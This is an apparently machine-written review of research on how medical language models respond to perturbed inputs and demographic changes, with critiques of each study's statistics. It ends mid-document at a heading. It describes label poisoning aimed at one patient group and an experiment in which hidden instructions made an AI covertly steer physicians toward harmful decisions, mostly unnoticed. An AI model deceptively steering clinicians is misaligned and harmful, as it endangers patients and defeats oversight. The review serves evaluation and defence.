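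Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, imitated patients more fully. They had a language model retell 1,000 MedQA cases in a clinical voice, in a voice shaped by money and work problems, and in one shaped by family and tradition. All 12 open models they tested did worse on the last two, by 9.6 percentage points on average. In one case, a patient with frontotemporal dementia says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", where the clinical version has "no hallucinations". Eight of 11 models correctly chose Pick's disease when given the clinical version, but eight of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which often causes hallucinations, when given the patient's version.

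Three physicians found no missing or altered facts in 300 retellings. But the patients' versions were more than twice as long as the clinical ones, and most added relevant details such as a home remedy. Singh and colleagues found that neither length nor added detail explained the gap in accuracy. In 84 of the retellings about money and work, the generator had also copied in the whole original case, and accuracy was still 6.8 points lower. The gap halved when the models first rewrote the patient's account as a clinical case before answering from it. Singh and colleagues treat the voices as templates rather than representations of real communities, which seems right, since the physicians found them less realistic than the clinical version.

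### Comparing models with people

Doctors' reactions can help determine whether "I think" should change a doctor's advice, a question that an answer key cannot settle. If doctors also change their advice after an edit, the edit probably altered something that matters, and it would be unfair to expect a model to ignore it.

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) provides such a comparison, using 800 texts based on 200 cases. Half of the cases came from OncQA and Reddit and appear in five versions: original, gender swapped, gender removed, uncertain and colourful. The other half were exam and dermatology cases, which appear as the original text, a conversation between two AI agents and a model's summary of that conversation. GPT-4, the two Llama models and a larger Palmyra-Med answered the same three treatment questions with yes or no. Three medical students from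 a group of 36 also read each text, though the paper calls them clinicians and experts.

The researchers concluded that gender and style influence models more than people. Their evidence is mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original text predicts the answer to the edited one:

MI = sum over answer pairs of P(a, b) × log₂[P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Here a is the answer to the original, b is the answer to the edited version, and P is the share of cases. The students scored higher in nearly every comparison, which the researchers interpreted as greater stability.

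Mutual information also depends on how varied the answers are, and the models' answers hardly varied. The models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended a test or referral. Suppose a model recommends managing at home for 2 of 100 patients, and the edit changes none of its answers. Its mutual information is 0.14 bits. Suppose the students recommend managing at home for 40 of 100 patients both before and after the edit, but change 20 individual answers, ten in each direction. Their mutual information is 0.26 bits, so they would look more stable than the model.

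The finding may still be true, but it needs flip rates to support it. The researchers did calculate flip rates for the conversations and summaries, and people's recommendations flipped more often than the models', by about 20 percentage points. Students who read summaries recommended self-care over 30% more often than those who read the originals, and tests and referrals 20% less often, while the models' average recommendations barely changed.

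No student saw two versions of the same case, which kept them from recognising it. But every "changed" answer therefore compares different students, who often disagreed even about the same text. Random disagreement would inflate the students' flip rate, but it would not produce a large shift in one direction. The summaries may have left out worrying findings, as Gourabathina and colleagues suggest. If so, the students were responding to what they read, and the models' stable answers are less reassuring than they seem.

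### Misspellings in fifteen languages

Most of these experiments used only English. *CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on health questions in 15 languages and grouped the languages into three tiers by available resources, such as training text. The high tier contains English, Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Spanish; the middle tier contains Bengali, Russian and Vietnamese; and the low tier contains Hausa, Nepali, Somali and Swahili.

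GPT-4o altered the questions by misspelling medical terms, mixing languages and scripts, adding distracting text or using confusing abbreviations. A fifth attack combined all four. Ghosh and colleagues then compared each model's answers to the original and altered questions by turning them into embeddings and calculating their similarity, where 1 is the maximum. The table averages their results by tier for one model of each type. (They give no Somali results for the combined attack.)

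| Model | Misspelling, high tier | Misspelling, middle | Misspelling, low | Combined, English | Combined, rest of high tier | Combined, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (commercial) | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama (large, open) | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| UltraMedical (medical) | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Qwen-2-1.5B (small, open) | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.46 |

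Across all attacks, Ghosh and colleagues rate DeepSeek-R1-Llama and OpenAI's small commercial model as the most robust and the small open models as the least robust. With misspellings, similarity falls from the high tier to the low tier, and the drop is much larger for the medical and small models than for DeepSeek-R1-Llama.

The combined attack follows a different pattern, with much higher scores in English than in any other language and little difference between French and Hausa. In English, three of the four models in the table scored lower when GPT-4o only added distracting text than when it combined all four changes. Gemini, for instance, scored 0.65 with distracting text alone and 0.74 with all four changes. The combination should lower scores at least as much as one of its parts, so the combined questions in English may have been milder than intended, which may explain part of the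 English lead.

Similarity to the original answer is also a weak measure of robustness, because opposite statements can have similar embeddings, as with the negated notes. One example asks whether high-dose metformin is safe for a patient with severely reduced kidney function, and a yes and a no could score as similar. A model can also score well by repeating a wrong answer and lose points for giving good advice in different words.

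The comparison between languages has further problems. Ghosh and colleagues did not measure how similar two answers to the same unaltered question are, so ordinary variation in wording could partly explain why similarity scores fell below 1. The embedding model may also represent Somali less well than English. Native speakers and bilingual reviewers rated the quality of the English questions 4.9 out of 5, the Somali ones 3.45 and the Bengali ones 3.1.

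Another part of CLINIC uses accuracy instead of embeddings, testing models on multiple-choice questions before and after the questions are rewritten in everyday language. No model lost more than about one percentage point in any language tier. GPT-4o-mini, for example, went from 76% to 75% in the high tier and from 59% to 58% in the low one. The models were much less accurate in the low-tier languages, but everyday wording hardly made this worse.

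### Typing errors that improve the score

Joshi (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, found the models more robust than expected. The experiment added typing errors, replaced words with others that sound alike, or deleted words, at three levels of severity. A GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT (an older medical encoder) classified the sentiment of tweets and the topic of medical abstracts. The GPT and Llama models also answered questions about medical notes.

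Performance improved or fell by less than 5% in 151 of 270 results. These results cover only 72 combinations of model, task and text damage, because many are different scores for the same run, such as accuracy and recall. Deleting words, which also removes information, did the most harm. It lowered performance by more than 5% in 16 of 24 combinations, compared with nine for typing errors and seven for sound-alike words.

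Some of the higher scores do not reflect better classification. One abstract about gallbladder cancer carried the label "digestive system disease", but the model classified it as a tumour, which was also correct. When the damage altered the words "carcinoma" and "cancer", the model switched to the expected label and its score rose.

### Unequal robustness and unequal exposure

Joshi's results, the nine-edit table and the losses that Singh and colleagues measured are averages over all texts. They don't compare patient groups, so they don't show a robustness gap. An average shift can still harm some groups more than others if those groups write in the affected style more often. Uncertain wording changed an extra 9.8% of the answers about self-care. If 40% of one group's messages and 20% of another's contained such wording, it would change about 3.9% of the first group's answers and 2.0% of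 the second's, even though the model was equally robust for both. None of these experiments measured how often real patients in each group write that way, which researchers would need to know to estimate this harm.

The difference between women and men on VISIT comes closest to a true robustness gap, because both groups received the same edits. Run-to-run variation and different illnesses could still explain some of it. In the diagnostic cases, the accuracy gaps between men and women after the edits mostly existed before them, so they are not robustness gaps. The gaps by guessed gender do not compare real groups of patients.

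CLINIC's misspelling results seem to show a gap between languages, especially for the medical and small models. Confirming it would require collecting repeated answers to the unaltered questions and checking whether the advice itself changed. Anyone could calculate separate flip rates for women and men from MedPerturb's public files, which list each patient's original gender beside the models' answers. But the gender and style tests include only 100 patients, so all but the largest gaps would be hard to tell from chance.

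## Race, sex and ethnicity changed in an otherwise identical case

Researchers can also make the patient's identity the perturbation. The symptoms, test results and question stay the same, but a white man becomes a Black man, or a woman becomes a man. This is a counterfactual test, because it asks what the model would have answered if the same patient had belonged to another group. For groups A and B,

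counterfactual flip rate = (cases answered differently as A and as B) / (all cases)

The robustness gap instead compares how the same edit, such as a typing error, affects two groups of patients. A model that ignored race completely would have a counterfactual flip rate of zero, but typing errors could still flip more answers for Black patients if their cases were closer to the decision boundary. Typing errors might affect both groups equally in a model that ordered an extra scan for everyone labeled Black, even though its counterfactual flip rate would be high.

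The two are easy to confuse because both produce flip rates that mention patient groups, and "demographic robustness" could describe either. (The identity tests in DAS, which changed 24% of answers, were counterfactual.) Some researchers also report a third number, the difference in accuracy between the two versions:

accuracy gap = (cases right only as A − cases right only as B) / (all cases)

If a model answers 12 of 100 cases correctly only when the patient is described as white, and 8 others only when the patient is described as Black, changing the race changes at least 20 answers, but accuracy differs by only 4 percentage points.

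### A sentence about race in notes used to predict death

In *Echoes of Biases*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on MIMIC-III notes to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. The model could not write text. They then added one sentence to every test note, regardless of the patient's actual race. The table shows recall, the share of notes from patients who died that the model flagged.

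| Sentence added to every note | Recall for deaths |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| "Pt is a Caucasian." | 46.0% |
| "Pt is an African American." | 40.6% |
| History of drug abuse | 42.7% |
| Caucasian, with a history of drug abuse | 41.4% |
| African American, with a history of drug abuse | 36.6% |

The second row is a useful control, since adding a short sentence about race had little effect there. Labeling the same patients African American, however, made the model miss another 5.7% of the deaths.

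An audit of overall accuracy would have missed this. The published averages imply that the share of survivors' notes classified correctly rose from 87.0% to 89.6%, because the model now predicted death less often. Survivors' notes are so much more common than those of patients who died that overall accuracy would also have risen, from 81.6% to about 83.0%.

Liu and colleagues focused mainly on stigmatising words such as "combative" and "noncompliant", which they link to the racial gap. The table gives little support for that link. Recall is 5.3 points lower with the African American label than with the Caucasian one, and 4.8 points lower when both versions also mention drug abuse, so the label and the mention of drug abuse seem to lower recall more or less independently. However, removing stigmatising words from the training notes did narrow one gap between real Black and white patients.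 In notes from the first 24 hours, the gap on a combined measure of precision and recall fell from 3.0 points to almost nothing.

On the full set of original notes, the model did slightly better for Black patients than for white patients, with recall averaged over deaths and survivors of 67.8% and 66.3% respectively. Adding the African American sentence to everyone's notes lowered the same measure by 1.6 points. Neither result is a robustness gap, and they can both hold because real groups differ in their illnesses and in how doctors write about them, while the added sentence changes only the label.

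### Six prefixes on 150 exam questions

Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested six newer models on 150 MedQA questions, with and without a prefix such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with". The six prefixes combined two sexes with three groups (White, Black and Hispanic). Adding a prefix changed the model's answer in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons with the unprefixed question (20.3%).

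The paper reports the lowest rate for MedGemma 27B (16.0%) and the highest for OpenBioLLM 8B (59.3%), but these rates must use a different unit from the overall rate of 20.3%. Each model contributed 900 comparisons, so the six models' rates should average 20.3%, but they average 36.0%. All six match whole numbers of questions out of 150 (24 for MedGemma), so they may count questions on which at least one prefix changed the answer. However, the paper also reports that one prefix changed more than 80% of OpenBioLLM's answers, which would put its rate above 80% by that count. MedGemma's true flip rate could be well below 16.0%. The paper classifies the direction of 68 of MedGemma's changed answers, and if those are all of them, the rate is 7.6%.

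The prefixes also changed much more than race and sex. In one case, a 25-year-old woman has double vision, and the altered text begins "A 45-year-old white male presents with a 25-year-old woman". The software was meant to keep an age stated at the start of a case and use 45 only when there was none. MedGemma changed its answer under four of the six prefixes. The patient's race, the apparent second patient or the grammar could have caused the change. MedGemma's original explanation also relied on the patient being a young adult, so a new answer for a 45-year-old might be reasonable.

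The opposite problem occurs in a question about interpreting a lymphoma study. The question describes no individual patient, so adding the prefix "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" could hardly affect the answer. MedGemma gave the same answer under all six prefixes, and the paper presents this as an example of robustness.

Comparing the prefixed versions with one another would remove some of these problems. The White and Black male versions of a question have the same default age and the same broken grammar, so a difference between them would be better evidence of an effect of race than a difference from the unprefixed baseline, which could come from adding any prefix.

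### How many answers would have changed anyway

The medical models ran at a temperature of 0.7, so some answers would have changed without any edit. If a model choosing between two answers gives its usual answer 89% of the time, two runs on the same case will differ about 20% of the time. Random variation of that size could account for the whole 20.3%. This is plausible for the weaker models, given how unstable Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B was on MedQA at the same temperature.

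The single baseline makes this worse. If a model gives an unusual answer to the original question and then its usual answer six times, the test records six changes. Purkayastha and colleagues had records of ten repeated runs per question and could have estimated this variation, but the paper reports no estimate.

The study also does not show which groups fared worse. A chart gives the change rate for each model and prefix, but the rate counts all changed answers, whether they became right or wrong, and the text does not compare groups. The study used GPT-4o mini, one of the tested models, to look for stereotypes in the explanations. The model flagged 3,128 of the 5,400 comparisons, and no clinician checked its judgements. In the double-vision case, it flagged the comparisons for the white man and the Black woman but not those for the white or Hispanic woman, although MedGemma had given all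 four the same new answer.

Purkayastha and colleagues call the prefixes a stress test and warn against treating the results as isolated effects of race or sex. The models tested are also weaker than current ones on these questions, with accuracies between 55% and 87%. Vals AI, which ranks models on benchmarks, has archived its MedQA ranking because almost all recently released models score over 95%.

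### Comparing a gender swap with a plain rewording

Repeating the original question measures only random variation, but a model may also react to any change of wording. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with DeepSeek-R1 on 919 MedQA cases. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of answers, while rewording one sentence without altering the gender changed 14.1%. The difference, about seven cases, is not statistically significant.

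A gender swap bundles several changes together, because replacing "he" with "she" also alters the tokens the model reads. Yang, Levy and colleagues therefore propose comparing each demographic edit with a rewording that changes a similar share of the tokens. For each case they calculate

excess shift = d(original, demographic edit) − d(original, rewording)

where d is the distance between the model's probabilities for the possible answers. If the average is clearly above zero, the demographic edit has a larger effect than ordinary rewording. Using probabilities also captures changes that a flip rate misses, such as a fall in the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%.

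They applied this method to MedPerturb, the set of gender and style edits from the previous section, and only 5 of 120 tests were significant, when about six would be expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold. This substantially weakens the original conclusion that the models were sensitive to gender and style in particular. The method can detect bias, however, since it found clear gender effects when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

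DeepSeek-R1 still changed about one answer in seven after the gender swap, which matters to patients even if a rewording would have changed as many. Equal flip rates can also hide a difference in direction. Suppose rewording moves 65 patients toward treatment and 65 away from it, while changing men to women moves 37 toward treatment and 100 away. The flip rates would be almost equal, but only the second edit would systematically deprive women of treatment. Yang, Levy and colleagues include a regression test to detect such differences in direction.

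### Making sure that only identity changed

Researchers sometimes fail to keep the rest of the text the same. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a check of 9,450 prompts that should have formed 1,890 sets differing only by race. After removing the race term and correcting "a" and "an", the researchers found other wording differences in 91% of the sets.

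*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, changes the patient's gender and name but keeps the symptoms, vital signs, history and medications the same. It excludes pregnancy and complaints involving the testicles, ovaries, prostate or cervix, because swapping the gender in those cases would make no medical sense. Its researchers ran 500 cases through a Gemini model twice at a temperature of 0 to measure run-to-run variation. Such baselines are especially useful in triage, where Young and Matthews report that gender swaps have changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of answers in five commercial models.

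Young and Matthews used a stricter comparison in their own pain experiments. They matched every patient with a white man who had the same case and the same random seed, a number that sets the software's random choices. They stated the patient's identity in some tests and gave only a name in others, because developers train models to respond carefully to race and sex, and an explicit label might trigger that caution. In the first experiment, they used two names for each group so that the result would not depend on the associations of a single name.

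As the first section reported, they found no significant differences after correction. They also found pain ratings equivalent across identities to within one point on a ten-point scale. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The white male reference patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings. The few differences within a single model that remained significant under a more lenient correction favoured Black patients.

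*Auditing Demographic Bias in Mistral* (2026) also concludes that an open model's exam performance is stable across demographic groups. Its test could reliably detect only differences of about 5.7 percentage points or more, so smaller gaps remain possible.

### Descriptions written to change the answer

Changing only a patient's race, sex or ethnicity usually produces small accuracy gaps. *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced a set of cases that differ only in gender and ethnicity. On these cases, the accuracy of GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o differed by 0.5 to 4.2 points between men and women and between white and Black patients.

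FairMedQA (2025) produces much larger gaps. According to Young and Matthews, it contains 4,806 question pairs built from 801 cases, and twelve models had accuracy gaps of 3 to 19 points. The number of pairs matches six versions of each case, in which the patient is White, Black, male, female, high-income or low-income.

Three language-model agents create these versions from a neutral case that refers only to "the patient". The first agent reads the question and the correct answer, then writes three sentences about the patient's social background. These sentences are meant to make a correct answer either more likely (a "favourable" description) or less likely (an "unfavourable" one) without changing the medical facts. The second agent works the description into the case, and the third, GPT-4o mini, answers the question. If its answer is the same as for the neutral case, the first agent is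 told so and tries again, for up to three rounds. People then review the results.

The repeated attempts raise the success rate, as they did in MedFuzz and DAS. When GPT-4.1 wrote the descriptions, 13.3% of those for Black patients changed the answer in the first round, another 11.4% in the second and 5.2% in the third. The finished cases also work best on the model used in the search, GPT-4o mini, which had accuracy gaps of 32 to 43 points, compared with 11 to 29 points for the five models in an early round of testing.

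A bigger problem is that the search treats the two patients in a pair differently. In a published example, both patients have bladder cancer and lose some hearing after chemotherapy. The white man is heterosexual, lives in an affluent suburb and attends a nationally recognised cancer centre. The Black man is bisexual, has a low income, attends a community clinic and was "not eligible for certain standard regimens" because of his insurance. The question is how the drug works against the cancer, so a remark about which drugs he could receive is medical evidence. GPT-4o inferred that both men had received cisplatin, but for the Black man it chose the mechanism that damages hearing instead of the one that kills the tumour.

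The resulting accuracy gap compares a description written to help with one written to mislead, so it can't be read as the effect of race. The obvious control is to reverse the instructions and write favourable descriptions for Black patients and unfavourable ones for white patients. If the gap reversed too, most of it would come from the descriptions. The early tests suggest that it does, since replacing the original patient with a neutral one made no significant difference to any of the five models' accuracy.

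FairMedQA is still useful for finding social details that can lead a model to a wrong answer, but not for estimating how often they do. Poverty and interrupted care appear in real notes and are more common in some groups than others.

### Changes that a model should notice

*DeVisE* changes age, gender and ethnicity in 1,001 intensive care notes, and also changes vital signs in the same notes. The changes to vital signs should alter the prediction, which helps detect a model that would pass a test that changed only gender or ethnicity because it gives every patient the same answer. Changing gender or ethnicity should have little effect unless it matters medically, while an older age can reasonably lengthen the predicted stay in intensive care.

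GPT-OSS-120B, which was stable because it almost never predicted death, shows why both halves of this standard are necessary. In stripped-down notes, changes to vital signs flipped only 1.6% of its mortality predictions, by far the lowest rate of the eight models. Its accuracy was 93%, but only 7% of the patients died, so a model that predicted survival for everyone would have the same accuracy and the same score (0.48) on the paper's combined measure of precision and recall.

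Among the demographic changes, age had the largest effect on predicted length of stay, as expected. Changing gender or ethnicity had a smaller effect on average but flipped up to 23% of predictions. Where the differences were significant, most models predicted longer stays for Black patients and shorter ones for women and for white, Asian and Pacific patients.

The 23% is hard to interpret. The main text of *DeVisE* doesn't specify whether it comes from full or stripped-down notes, and changes to vital signs flipped an average of 3.4% of length-of-stay predictions with full notes and 29.0% with stripped-down ones. The researchers also shuffled the order of the items in stripped-down notes, which could have caused some flips if the order differed between the two versions. The predictions were barely better than chance even before the changes. The models chose among four about equally common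 ranges and were right 29% of the time with full notes and 26% with stripped-down ones. Most flips therefore replaced one prediction that was close to a guess with another, but a consistent shift for Black patients would still matter if a hospital used the predictions to plan beds.

Purkayastha and colleagues also tested responsiveness by asking each model for the smallest clinical change that would make a different answer correct. Only 228 of 900 attempts succeeded. In one success, MedGemma doubled a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which doubled the correct first dose of the blood thinner heparin from 1,500 to 3,000 units. In one failure, GPT-4o mini changed a 24-year-old man with an inflamed bowel to a woman, and the answer correctly stayed the same. MedGemma succeeded most often (63.3%) and also had the lowest change rate under the demographic prefixes, so that low rate was probably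 not just due to insensitivity to clinical details.

### When identity is medical evidence

Some answers should change with the patient. A pregnancy test makes sense for a young woman with abdominal pain but not for a man born male. The case for using race is weaker, but Liu and colleagues list examples where it provides some medical information. A mutation linked to haemochromatosis, a disease of iron overload, is common in northern Europeans. About 54% of white people, 34% of Black people and 14% of East Asians break down certain drugs slowly, which can make the drugs more toxic.

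How much such information should affect a diagnosis depends on the other evidence, and can be calculated with Bayes' rule, as in the previous section. Suppose a disease affects 5% of one group and 1% of another, and a patient's symptoms are 30 times as common in people who have the disease as in people who don't. The probability of disease is then about 61% in the first group and 23% in the second, so a model that names the most likely diagnosis could correctly give different answers for the two groups. If a test result raises that ratio from 30 to 1,000, the probabilities become 98% and 91%, and the model should give the same answer for both.

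This justifies small adjustments for specific diseases, but not considering race in every case. Race is also a crude proxy for the relevant biology. A model that treated every white patient as a slow metaboliser and every Black patient as a fast one would misclassify 46% of the white patients and 34% of the Black patients. A genetic test would show which type an individual patient is. Liu and colleagues also warn that using race can reinforce stereotypes, for example by making a model more likely to suspect some groups of drug abuse.

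In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs’ clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues found larger demographic effects when the medical evidence was unclear. They gave twelve models 100 invented emergency cases, each in a neutral version and in 33 versions that described the patient differently, and repeated every combination ten times. In ambiguous cases, the models referred Black transgender women for mental health care 12.2 percentage points less often than patients in the neutral version. The difference was 9.1 points for Black patients who were homeless and 7.7 points for homeless patients whose race was not given.

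The neutral control and the repetitions make this better evidence than a single pair of answers, although the confidence intervals may be too narrow if they treat every response as independent. Ambiguity alone doesn't explain why referrals moved in one direction, and it is hard to think of a medical reason for the 12-point drop. It is less clear whether the drop is harmful, because a mental health referral for a dizzy patient can be needed care or a way of dismissing an ear or brain disorder that nobody has ruled out.

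An answer key for counterfactual tests would therefore need a separate answer for each version of a case. Clinicians would decide in advance whether the new age, sex or ethnicity should change the answer, and in which direction. A model would lose marks for changing an answer that should stay the same or keeping one that should change.

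## Consequences for patients, and what protects them

A changed answer in an experiment harms nobody. For a real patient to come to harm, something has to alter the input, the model's answer has to flip, the new answer has to be worse for the patient, and the staff have to miss it. Patient groups can differ at every step, so flip rates are only part of the argument that input changes harm some groups more than others. For a group G,

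expected harm(G) = share of inputs altered × flip rate × share of flips in a harmful direction × share that nobody catches × average severity

Each share applies to the cases that remain after the step before.

### Equal flip rates and unequal harm

Suppose two groups of 10,000 patients have the same flip rate, so the robustness gap is zero. The percentages in this table are invented.

| Step | Group A | Group B |
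|---|---|---|
| Input is altered | 10% (1,000 patients) | 20% (2,000) |
| Answer flips | 10% (100) | 10% (200) |
| New answer gives too little care | 50% (50) | 70% (140) |
| Nobody catches it | 40% (20) | 60% (84) |
| Serious harm follows | 10% (2) | 10% (8.4) |

Group B suffers 4.2 times as much serious harm, although an audit of flip rates would have rated the model equally robust for both groups. The 4.2 is the product of three smaller differences: altered inputs are twice as common in group B, flips in that group are 1.4 times as likely to go toward too little care, and staff are 1.5 times as likely to miss them.

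A defence that halved everyone's flip rate would leave that ratio unchanged but would prevent 4.2 cases of serious harm in group B and one in group A. A real robustness gap might cause no extra harm if the more fragile group's inputs were seldom altered. The example also ignores flips toward too much care, which can hurt patients through unnecessary drugs or surgery.

### Which steps have evidence

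The first step is mostly an assumption. None of the experiments on writing style measured how often real patients in each group write in the tested way, and nobody appears to have counted deliberate attacks on medical language models in ordinary use. There is some indirect evidence about gaps in records. In emergency visits at Johns Hopkins, lists of patients' conditions stayed empty slightly more often for Black patients than for white patients.

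There is far more evidence on how often edits flip a model's answer than on the direction of the change, but most of it averages over all patients. The best result on direction comes from advice on whether a patient should see a clinician. Edits shifted that advice toward less care more often for women than for men, though the sample had only about 200 cases.

The systematic review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) covered 24 studies published between January 2018 and July 2024. Of these, 22 identified bias. Fifteen of the 16 studies on gender found it, as did 10 of the 11 on race or ethnicity.

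Those counts look slightly too high. The review's summary table lists four studies with no or minimal bias, not two, and two of the 11 studies on race found no significant difference. Several of the 24 studies also have little to do with patients, covering instead recommendation letters, advice to students, and the adjectives that Spanish models use for women and men. Omar and colleagues warn that studies with negative results are less likely to be published, which would inflate the proportion further.

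Most of these studies compare what a model writes or predicts about different people, which is closer to the counterfactual question than to the robustness gap. They do not examine whether a clinician would have acted on the answer. Seven studies tried to reduce the bias, four with prompts and three with debiasing algorithms, and six of the seven reported some success.

Evidence is scarcest on how severely these errors would harm patients. Allaf and Ozcan graded errors by what would happen if a clinician acted on them, but only in orthodontics. Researchers test models on stored notes and invented cases, so they can't observe injuries because no patient receives the changed answer.

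### Poisoning aimed at one group

An attacker can also choose which group to harm. *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a University of Maryland study, demonstrated this with a network that detects signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. The researchers took a dataset of 26,684 images, picked one group by sex, age or both, and changed the labels on some of its training images from pneumonia to "no finding". They tested seven rates, from 0% to 100% of the group's pneumonia images, and left the other groups' labels unchanged. The network then missed more pneumonia in the targeted group.

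To measure vulnerability, the researchers calculated how much more often the network missed pneumonia in the group than in all patients, and fitted the curve

difference = 1 / (1 + e^(−α − νr))

where r is the share of labels changed and α is a constant. The slope ν is the vulnerability score. If it is positive, the group falls behind as the poisoning increases.

Women scored 3.91 when they were the target, and men scored 3.59 when they were. In the attack on women, men scored exactly −3.91, and the two sexes' scores were also exact opposites in two other X-ray collections. This would be a strange coincidence if the calculation used the size of each difference, unless the groups were equally large. The calculation may have used only whether a group did worse than average. If so, the score measures how reliably poisoning puts a group behind, but not how many more diagnoses are missed. That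 would also help explain why patients over 80 scored only 0.89 despite a large gap in missed diagnoses, although the researchers attribute the low score to the small sample.

The attack did not always affect the patients it targeted. When the researchers poisoned the labels of female patients up to age 20, those patients scored −0.18, while male patients of the same age scored 1.99. The bias against women carried over to the other two collections, with scores of 3.18 and 3.12. The attack on patients under 20 did not carry over, but those collections contain no children.

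The researchers call such attacks undetectable because overall performance hardly changes. Testing each group separately on correctly labelled images could still reveal the problem. A developer who relied on the validation data would have more trouble finding it, because the attack poisons those labels too.

This experiment concerns images and training labels, not clinical text, and it doesn't show that altering a patient's note works better on one group than another. Yang and colleagues poisoned the training data of medical language models, but they did not target a particular patient group. An attacker could probably do so easily, since notes routinely state age and sex and a text search could find those from the chosen group.

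### Whether doctors catch the errors

Defenders of medical AI often reply that a doctor makes the final decision and will notice a bad answer. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 225 physicians from 42 countries. All of them worked in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar emergencies, and they made diagnostic and treatment decisions about anonymised cases from that field.

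Each physician used the same AI model under two sets of hidden instructions, one to steer the physician toward the correct option and one to steer them toward a harmful option. A panel of experts had agreed on both options beforehand.

Across 2,485 decision points, the rate of harmful decisions was 2% with the helpful instructions and 49% with the harmful ones. Correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%. Under the harmful instructions, 190 of the 225 physicians made at least one harmful decision, and 141 of those 190 reported nothing unusual about the AI. Only two physicians reported suspecting systematic steering or manipulation. More experienced physicians had no clear advantage.

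The 2% error rate comes from physicians whom the model was steering toward the right answer, so the difference of 47 percentage points compares a helpful assistant with an adversarial one. It doesn't show how many of the harmful decisions the physicians would have made without any assistant.

The experiment also differs from most of those in the earlier sections because the attack changed the model's instructions rather than the patient's data. A model instructed to mislead can tailor what it says to the doctor and keep arguing for the wrong answer throughout a conversation. A model given a false potassium value has no such instructions, and it may drop the wrong diagnosis as soon as the doctor mentions a normal electrocardiogram. By this reasoning, doctors should catch more of the errors caused by altered inputs.

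However, an altered record can mislead the doctor directly. In Barrit and colleagues' experiment, the case information was correct, so physicians could have used it to reject the advice. If someone changes a sodium value in the hospital's own system, the doctor sees the same false number as the model, and checking the record only confirms the error. The 49% is therefore not an estimate of how often doctors would miss a perturbed input, and the true rate could be higher or lower. But it gives reason to doubt that a doctor's presence is a sufficient safeguard. The experiment compared instructions, not patient groups, so it is still an assumption that doctors miss more errors for some groups.

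### Checking a diagnosis against the evidence

Software around the model can also check an answer before anyone sees it. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, built such a system, called an evidence harness. They tested it on 1,050 published case reports, revealing about 26 findings per case one at a time. After each finding, the model could wait or choose one of ten diagnoses, and its first choice was final.

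Models often chose too soon. Qwen3-8B, the smallest of nine models in the initial tests, answered before the evidence was sufficient in 99% of cases. When Feng and colleagues blocked early answers, accuracy in the affected cases rose by 30 to 48 percentage points across the nine models. A hospital could not use this block, because it depends on knowing in advance which finding settles the case. The harness tries to achieve something similar without that knowledge:

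1. It retrieves reference pages, compiled from other case reports, about findings that distinguish easily confused diseases.
2. The model proposes a diagnosis or waits.
3. The same model, in a separate session, reviews the proposal and quotes the findings that support it.
4. A program checks that each quotation appears word for word in the patient's record.
5. The harness submits the diagnosis only if the reviewer accepts it and the quotations match. Otherwise it waits for the next finding.

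Feng and colleagues inserted repeated, irrelevant or paraphrased text that should not affect the diagnosis into the cases. Depending on the model and the text, this changed 8.3% to 31.7% of outcomes without the harness and 1.1% to 3.8% with it. They also inserted misleading evidence for a particular wrong diagnosis. The models submitted that diagnosis in 27% to 66% of cases without the harness and 6% to 16% with it, so the defence also helped against something close to a targeted attack. Accuracy on the original cases rose for all five models, so the harness did not become stable by ignoring the evidence.

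The flip rates without the harness are hard to interpret, partly because an outcome counted as changed if the model diagnosed one version of a case and never answered the other. Claude Opus 4.8 left 60% of the original cases unanswered without the harness, so some of its 31% flip rate probably comes from cases where it answered only one version. The three kinds of inserted text also had almost the same effect on each model, as the three kinds of personal detail did in DAS. Run-to-run variation could produce that pattern, and repeating the unaltered cases would show how much of the flip rate it explains.

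The checking steps also accounted for only part of the gain in accuracy. On a subset of 200 cases, Claude's accuracy was 37.5% under the original procedure. It rose to 75% when Feng and colleagues made only procedural changes, shortening the record of Claude's past actions and changing how the software handled its responses. The full harness reached 86.5%. For Qwen3.8-27B, the same procedural changes lowered accuracy from 59.5% to 57.5%, and the reference pages and the review raised it to 75.5%.

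The harness helped less when models received a patient's notes all at once, as they usually do. It changed accuracy on one set of diagnostic questions by −0.6 to +4.1 percentage points. All five models did better when Feng and colleagues removed the reviewing step and kept the reference pages, perhaps because a rejected answer counted as an error and the models would receive no further evidence.

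The quotation check confirms that a finding is in the record, but not that it is true. A forged laboratory value would pass, and the harness could return a wrong diagnosis supported by an accurate quotation. Other findings in the record might still contradict the forged value, which is presumably why the harness resisted much of the misleading evidence.

### Training on attacks can cost accuracy

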